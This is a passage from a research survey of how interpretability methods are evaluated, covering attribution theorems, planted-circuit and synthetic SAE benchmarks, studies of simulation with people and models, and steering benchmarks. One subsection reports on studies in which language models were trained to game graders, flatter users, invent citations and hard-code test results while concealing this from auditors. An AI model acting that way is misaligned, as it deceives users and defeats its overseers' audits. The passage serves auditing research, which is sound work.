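The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, but later papers describe it more broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, take it to mean that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. If the model itself is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly.

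The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, but these tests treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map.

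*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two features always have the same value, one model may use only the first and another only the second, yet their predictions can be identical. A ranking that reflects what each model uses must differ between the two models, while a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them or leave the features tied. This is mainly a problem for people who want to learn which feature matters in the world, because each ranking can still be correct about its own model.

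### Ways to narrow the choice

One response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. In their language model experiment, linear maps distinguished the trained network from the random one. But researchers have found networks that encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity as with probes, and there is no general rule for how to balance the two.

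Another response is to ask questions that the competing explanations answer differently. For attribution, this can mean changing a feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and, after n evaluations, detects sensitivity to the feature with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

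where δ is the range of feature values and ε is the smallest change in the output that matters. If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together. With ten features, a similar level of reliability takes about 20,000 evaluations.

Researchers can also choose between explanations based on simplicity and other qualities that scientists value in a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) developed such criteria for explanations of neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts these preferences as a legitimate way to narrow the options, but the two-pathway example shows that they don't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit didn't yield a single explanation in their experiments either. They also questioned whether one extra unit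 is a good reason to reject a very different explanation.

A more pragmatic answer is that a useful explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Some choices in explaining neural networks are also harmless, such as which activation a researcher labels 1. The choice matters when competing explanations predict different results for something a user plans to do, as {A} and {A, B} do for disabling A. A researcher who cannot choose between them should report both. Méloux and colleagues note that papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, which assumes that there is only one.

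Sarpong and Commey make a related recommendation for attribution maps. They argue that every method depends on choices such as how to define a feature's absence and which baseline to use, so asking which of two maps is correct often makes no sense until someone has specified those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may arise simply because the methods measure different things.

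### How common the problem is in trained networks

None of these theorems shows how often a trained network has several incompatible explanations that researchers could not tell apart. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists, but an ordinary search might not find one that also works on new inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the worst-case models in a large class, which training might rarely produce. Their experiments are more direct evidence about trained networks, but only for attribution scores on two kinds of question.

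Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in trained networks, but they had to use tiny ones because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size. They accept that the problem might be absent from large language models, but argue that anyone who believes this should demonstrate it. In their experiments, larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks had fewer. Language models are much larger and perform far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

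## Tests on networks and data whose answer is known in advance

When there is no known correct explanation to check an interpretability method against, researchers can build a dataset or network for which they know part of the explanation in advance. They then run the method without giving it that information and score its output against what they know. For such tests, researchers have inserted objects into photographs, algorithms into transformers, and undesirable behaviors into language models.

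### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of places such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 100,000 images covering every combination of ten objects and ten scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. To check what each network relied on, they tested both on images without the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

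An attribution map should give a dog in the image a higher score for the object network than for the scene network, even though the exact score it should get is unknown. Among the attribution maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks.

Yang and Kim also varied how many of the ten scenes contained dogs during training. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut a scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs, removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell closely in line with the dog's shrinking effect on accuracy. Guided Backpropagation's scores hardly changed, and the dog's outline stayed visible in its maps, much as object outlines had when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in 2018.

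Another test used only the scene network, which was usually more confident without the pasted object. The object should therefore score lower than the patch of scene it covers. Random scores would pass about half the time. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, although the plain gradient had shown little contrast between the two networks. The ranking of methods therefore depends on what a user wants to know.

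In the last test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it to an image barely affected the network's class scores. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog a much higher score than they gave the same region without it. These high scores may not be errors, because Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores in each map. If one part of the dog raised a class score and another part lowered it by as much, a correct map would also highlight the dog once its negative scores were removed.

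### Cues that the user does not suspect

A planted cue can also simulate a fault that someone wants to find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that had no animal in them. The team compared the network's attribution maps with a mask that covered only the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods and below 0.08 for the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad.

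All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second mask. The team had weighted this mask by the attribution map of the background without an animal, so a high score mainly shows that adding the animal did not change the map much.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when users, unlike the researchers in that experiment, don't know where to look. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag or stripes, or blurred the background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class trained with the cue. For a "normal" network, the figure had to be below 10%.

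The table gives the average SSIM for the hospital tag. "Tag mask" means an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Task and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays: tag-reliant network against tag mask | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays: normal network against tag mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hand X-rays: the two networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
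| Dogs: tag-reliant network against tag mask | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: normal network against tag mask | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs: the two networks on untagged images | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Someone who suspects that a network relies on the tag, and has tagged images, will see the tag highlighted in the maps, but the maps also highlight it for a network that ignores it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag mask better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. Guided Backpropagation matched the mask best for both networks, as one might expect of a method that traces whatever is prominent in the image.

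Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may only have images without it, so the maps can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods do not reveal unknown cues, but their results are slightly less negative than that. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the maps from the two networks had a similarity of around 0.4, which the paper's scale treats as weak, so the maps had changed. A user would need a clean network for comparison to notice this, and still wouldn't know what the cue was. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues.

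The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The 2022 study found the same with TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user supplies. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them specifically. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, its results for the faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly.

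### Programs compiled into transformers

Planted cues determine what a network relies on, but not how it computes its answer. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote the algorithm themselves, using a tool of the same name that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training.

One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each letter as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention layer then averages the marks up to each position. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running fraction. Researchers can therefore check whether a method for finding where a network stores a quantity, such as the running fraction, picks out the one correct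 dimension.

The drawback is that compiled networks don't resemble trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and each quantity has separate directions. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions to make quantities overlap, but the unused components stayed at zero.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network. During training they swapped activations between inputs, as in an interchange intervention, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's after the same swap.

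A network can still pass every swap while components outside the plan also affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues swapped activations in those components too and penalised any change in the output. This also addresses backup pathways, since a spare copy of the computation would incur the penalty as soon as a swap made it affect the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation input. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the IOI task.

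Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced activations with their averages, only the intended components affected the output, but when they used zeros instead, other components had effects as well. They note, though, that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

They used the 16 main networks to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison using circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does, was not significantly different from ACDC.

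### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes one network with a planted circuit and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its four tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

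The planted network implements a known IOI circuit, so its score is the AUROC for telling the circuit's connections from the rest. The ordinary models have no answer key. For them, Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C reproduces:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The circuits come in ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The score is the distance |1 − f| averaged over circuit size, so a perfect method would score 0.

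| Method | Planted IOI circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Easier science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
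| Same, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Most methods beat random circuits by a wide margin, whereas some attribution maps and SAE scores did not do as well against their own baselines. The planted and ordinary columns partly agree. Averaging gradients over activations does well on IOI in both, and scoring whole components does badly in both. But exact patching was best on GPT-2 and worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given this slow method too few examples. Information flow routes, which compares the outputs and inputs of components without intervening, found the planted connections fairly well but did worse than random circuits on IOI in Llama.

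It is hard to know how much these reversals show, because they come from a single planted network. The two scores also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the connections the model uses, as the two-pathway example showed.

In the other track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables in the model's activations. For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer. Interchange interventions on Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted output 77% of the time with distributed alignment search (DAS), 63% with selected neurons, 51% with selected SAE latents and 44% with the whole activation vector, averaged over layers and test sets. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The comparison between neurons and latents is fairer because the same procedure selected both.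 Across the benchmark, the latents were generally no better than the neurons.

Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. On Gemma, every method performed at chance. The researchers point out that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. If they had planted the variable in the model themselves, they could have attributed the failure to the methods.

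*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on these baselines by combining several circuit-finding methods and, in the second track, made substantial gains with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' proof about flexible maps is a reason to be cautious about those second-track gains. MIB has some protection because its private IOI test uses names that do not occur in the public data.

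### SAEs with 16,384 known features

The SAE experiment by Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features that were active independently of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial features that are more like those in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active at once.

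They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the feature whose direction was closest. They treated each latent as a detector for its matched feature and computed its F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so a simple detector could recover these features.

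The features in this test are straight directions by construction, so the SAEs' poor results can't be explained by the common defence that real networks may not store features that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the results to the SAEs and their training. Part of the difficulty comes from having four times as many features as latents, which encourages a latent to mix several features. They chose this mismatch because, they argue, SAEs for real language models are also too small to hold every feature.

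Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but were poor at recovering the features. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. With real activations, whose true features are unknown, the researchers could have measured only the improvement in variance explained.

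*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to test the benchmarks themselves. It includes 35 trained SAEs, two with random weights, one with shuffled decoder vectors, and a perfect one made from the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the random and shuffled ones last.

### Language models with planted habits

Auditors of language models try to find bad behaviour that a model does not admit to. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of auditors found it. This result doesn't show how much of their success came from interpretability tools and how much came from other methods.

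In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. They trained each habit in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the model's behaviour. Then they trained the models not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

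The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and tool. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the habit. With ten guesses it can succeed by chance, so the differences between tools matter more than the success rates.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts, then returned all of the tested model's replies without looking inside it. Success reached 58.0% when the prompts were raw text for the model to continue, 53.2% when the model had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the start of the model's answer.

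Interpretability tools did worse. Five of them raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their habit from documents and had only imitated evasive answers. They made almost no difference for habits planted with conversations, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points when training had penalised confessions. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

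SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with a describer that answers questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the prompt-writing tools.

These rates depend on the agent's skill as well as the tool. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed the agent a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might have followed up on that latent, so the low scores are stronger evidence about how useful the tools were to this agent than about what information the tools contain.

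### Whether results carry over to ordinary models

Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, and both Gupta and colleagues and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make similar arguments for their benchmarks. The argument works if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. InterpBench's networks seem not to meet that condition. Gupta and colleagues found that these networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfection, and suggested this as a reason gradient-based methods did badly. Edge attribution patching was one of those methods, but its failure on the planted networks did not predict its performance on ordinary models in MIB, where its circuits were often nearly as good as the best.

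Success on a planted case has the opposite weakness, because planting may leave traces that ordinary training would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent inferred the subject of narrow fine-tuning data by comparing a model's activations before and after the fine-tuning. The agent was significantly more accurate than agents that could only prompt the model. But a behavior that emerged gradually from varied training data might not leave such a compact trace.

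The way a habit is planted can also help tools that only prompt the model. Having models continue raw text, the format in which they had learned the habit, exposed 86.6% of habits planted with documents when the models had only imitated evasive answers, and 82.6% when training had penalised confessions. On models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Results that vary this much with how the same habit was planted could also be different for a habit that nobody planted.

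On the synthetic SAE data, Matryoshka SAEs recover features well but reconstruct poorly, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse, which matches what researchers had seen with real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly those features correlate. But Matryoshka SAEs still led on recovery, and Matching Pursuit SAEs on reconstruction, when the researchers varied the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and how often features were active. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on a particular guess, although real networks may have kinds of structure that the synthetic data lacks.

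Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways. Researchers can also use faults that arose by themselves and whose cause can be checked afterwards, such as an early version of Claude sometimes answering English prompts in Russian. Such cases are rare, and researchers can't produce dozens of them on demand.

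## Tests with people and on practical tasks

AuditBench scored tools by whether an AI agent found more planted habits with a tool than without it. Researchers make a similar comparison on ordinary networks. They give people an explanation, or give engineers a method, and measure whether it helps them do a task better than something simpler would.

### Predicting what a network will do

In a simulation test, participants predict a network's output with and without the explanation. If the explanation is informative about the network's behavior, their predictions should improve when they have it. Asking participants whether they find an explanation clear or convincing measures only its plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* manually examined chains of thought and concluded that plausibility and the usual measures of faithfulness need not improve together.

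Participants can do well on a badly designed simulation test without understanding the network. LIME displays an estimate of the network's output, so anyone who sees the LIME explanation of an input can read the prediction from it. Participants can also give the true answer, which usually matches the output of a good network. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented both problems by not explaining the inputs used to test participants and by choosing inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them.

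In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions on the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the network's prediction, then predicted its output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

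Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. One network judged film reviews, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal tested LIME, three other methods, and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule under which the network nearly always makes the same prediction. Prototypes show a similar known case, and decision-boundary explanations show edits that would flip the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two group the same responses in different ways.

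| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) gave significant improvements, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons. Most of the confidence intervals extend about 10 points either way, so the study could also have missed real benefits.

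In one of the failures, Anchor explained a positive prediction by the presence of the word "bittersweet". The edited review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for judging the edited review.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the prediction. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, yet the composite hardly helped on income records. For film reviews, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy as a rating rose from 4 to 5 ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 5.2. A modest link between ratings and usefulness is therefore possible, but this result does not justify replacing the test with ratings.

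### Predicting what a single unit responds to

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict the activations of single units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would score 50%. The study covered 767 units in nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed its quality checks.

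People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Synthesised images helped less. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, an early image network, and some seemed harder.

The 80% came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance. People had learned what the unit's most extreme inputs look like, but little about its ordinary behaviour. This is a milder form of the problem with BERT's strongest examples, and any score based only on top examples is likely to be too high for the same reason.

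### Language models as the participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Many researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses one to predict how another model will answer altered questions about a text. Among explanations based on attribution scores, showing the single most influential sentence helped most. Having a language model rewrite that evidence as fluent prose added very little.

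Researchers disagree about whether a model's explanations of its own answers pass this test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), report that such explanations consistently helped an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for either of two Qwen models, using five models ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8 as observers. It suggests that the results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of task.

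The same paper trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones. The explanations made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the answer. A weak simulator may gain even from unreliable hints, while a strong one can already predict well from the transcript, so believing them is more likely to make its predictions worse. Testing with only one simulator could therefore have made the training look like a success or a failure, depending on which simulator was used.

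*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes another problem: a language model acting as the simulator can make its predictions without using the explanation. For example, it might solve the question itself and predict that the other model will give the same answer. Comparing its predictions with and without the explanation shows whether the explanation helped. But if the simulator is already nearly perfect without the explanation, even a very good one can barely improve its score.

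The choice of altered inputs matters as much as the choice of simulator. Suppose a model refuses requests that contain the word "bomb", but explains that it refuses dangerous requests. This explanation predicts its behaviour well on ordinary requests but fails on a question about bath bombs, so a test without such cases would miss the error. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses a similar rule about "bomb" to argue that an accurate explanation is useful even when it describes a bad policy, because users can then predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. It proposes training models to give explanations that make their behaviour easier to predict. Such training makes the choice of test inputs even more important, since a model could learn explanations that work only on the inputs used for scoring.

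### Explanations that help people get the right answer

Other studies test whether explanations help people do a task with an AI system. Unlike in simulation, people try to give the correct answer rather than predict the model's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model whether it was right or wrong. When people had no sources to check, seeing an explanation raised their accuracy to 78.2% when the model was right and lowered it to 17.2% when the model was wrong.

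Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles with a missing panel and on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Each group had 20 people. Each participant solved ten problems, and the AI's suggested answer was right on six. "Recovery" is how often people rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right answer. All figures are percentages.

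| Support | Puzzles: agreed when AI was right | Puzzles: recovery | Puzzles: accuracy | LSAT: agreed when AI was right | LSAT: recovery | LSAT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | – | – | 53.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With AI-written explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 | 57.0 | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| With heat map | – | – | 55.0 | – | – | – |
| With expert's explanation | – | – | – | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
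| With AI's probabilities | 75.8 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

The first version of the paper concluded that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. It also concluded that, on the puzzles, these explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The evidence for this second conclusion was weak, because each recovery rate rests on 80 answers from 20 people. The first version also gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for recovery and accuracy, so recovery may not have been tested separately.

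The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has a more modest conclusion. Cohen and colleagues now report that the differences in recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy on the puzzles either. They conclude that no kind of support was best on both tasks. They list several differences between the two experiments, including the AI model and the quality of its explanations, so the contrasting results cannot be attributed to pictures versus words.

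The first version also said that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly. Its group averages don't fit this claim well, since the type of support with the highest ratings in each experiment also gave the highest accuracy. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which 27 people answered each puzzle three times. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When an explanation was added, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

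A larger preregistered study supports the same conclusion. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer did about as well as those who saw only the answer. Further analysis linked overestimation to how appealing people found the reasoning, not to how much they trusted it.

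None of these experiments measures faithfulness. A sound argument for an LSAT answer helps the reader even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

### Steering and concept detection

Interpretability methods can also compete directly with simple tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set two tasks for each of 500 concepts. In detection, a method had to tell whether a passage contained the concept. In steering, it had to make a language model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score was

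3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three was 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores nothing.

Most of the competing methods learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept. Difference-in-means takes the average activation with the concept, subtracts the average without it, and steers by adding the resulting vector. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, a new method introduced with the benchmark, learns one direction for both tasks. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

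| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, steered more than five times as well as SAE latents by this score. The SAEs did poorly partly because the descriptions of their latents came from an automated system that often misses abstract ideas. Choosing the latent from labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

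The word-count baseline scored 0.914 without using any information from the network. A language model had written the passages containing each concept, and the words it chose were often enough to identify the concept. The best method scored only 0.028 higher, so the detection scores are weaker evidence about the network's internal concepts than they seem to be. Good detection also doesn't guarantee good steering, since the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering.

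Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled latents with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, give their posts. A latent active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

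The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, while LoRA was tested on the benchmark's original list. Their simpler labels also improved the scores for prompting. But the labels don't explain all of the SAE's improvement, because the latents nearly matched prompting with the same labels on the part of the score that measures the concept itself. The result is good evidence that poor descriptions held SAEs back, but weaker evidence that SAEs are a competitive way to steer.

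Bazzani and Mossing's natural language autoencoder did beat a simple baseline, but the baseline was only Qwen3-8B reading the text itself.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on training probes with scarce or messy data, a task that should suit them. An SAE's latents contain no information that the activations lack, but if each latent stands for one concept, a probe that uses a few latents might learn faster from such data than a probe on the raw activations.

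They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each one, they imagined a researcher who trains several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the researcher's options improved the final result on test data. This avoids the common mistake of making a new method look better than it is by trying many versions and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

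With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. When the team flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe did no better than plain logistic regression, a simple linear probe.

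SAE probes also tended to perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. Its description mentioned living rooms but did not indicate that the latent responded mainly to the English words.

An earlier study by Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that such an advantage could come mostly from reading more of the text. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use every token but ordinary probes still read only the last, that figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against ordinary probes that could also use every token and learned which ones to attend to.

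SAEs did seem to help find faults in datasets. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical, but logistic regression also found such errors. The latent scored higher than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Disagreeing with the given labels more often would be enough to produce this pattern.

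### Whether practical results should decide

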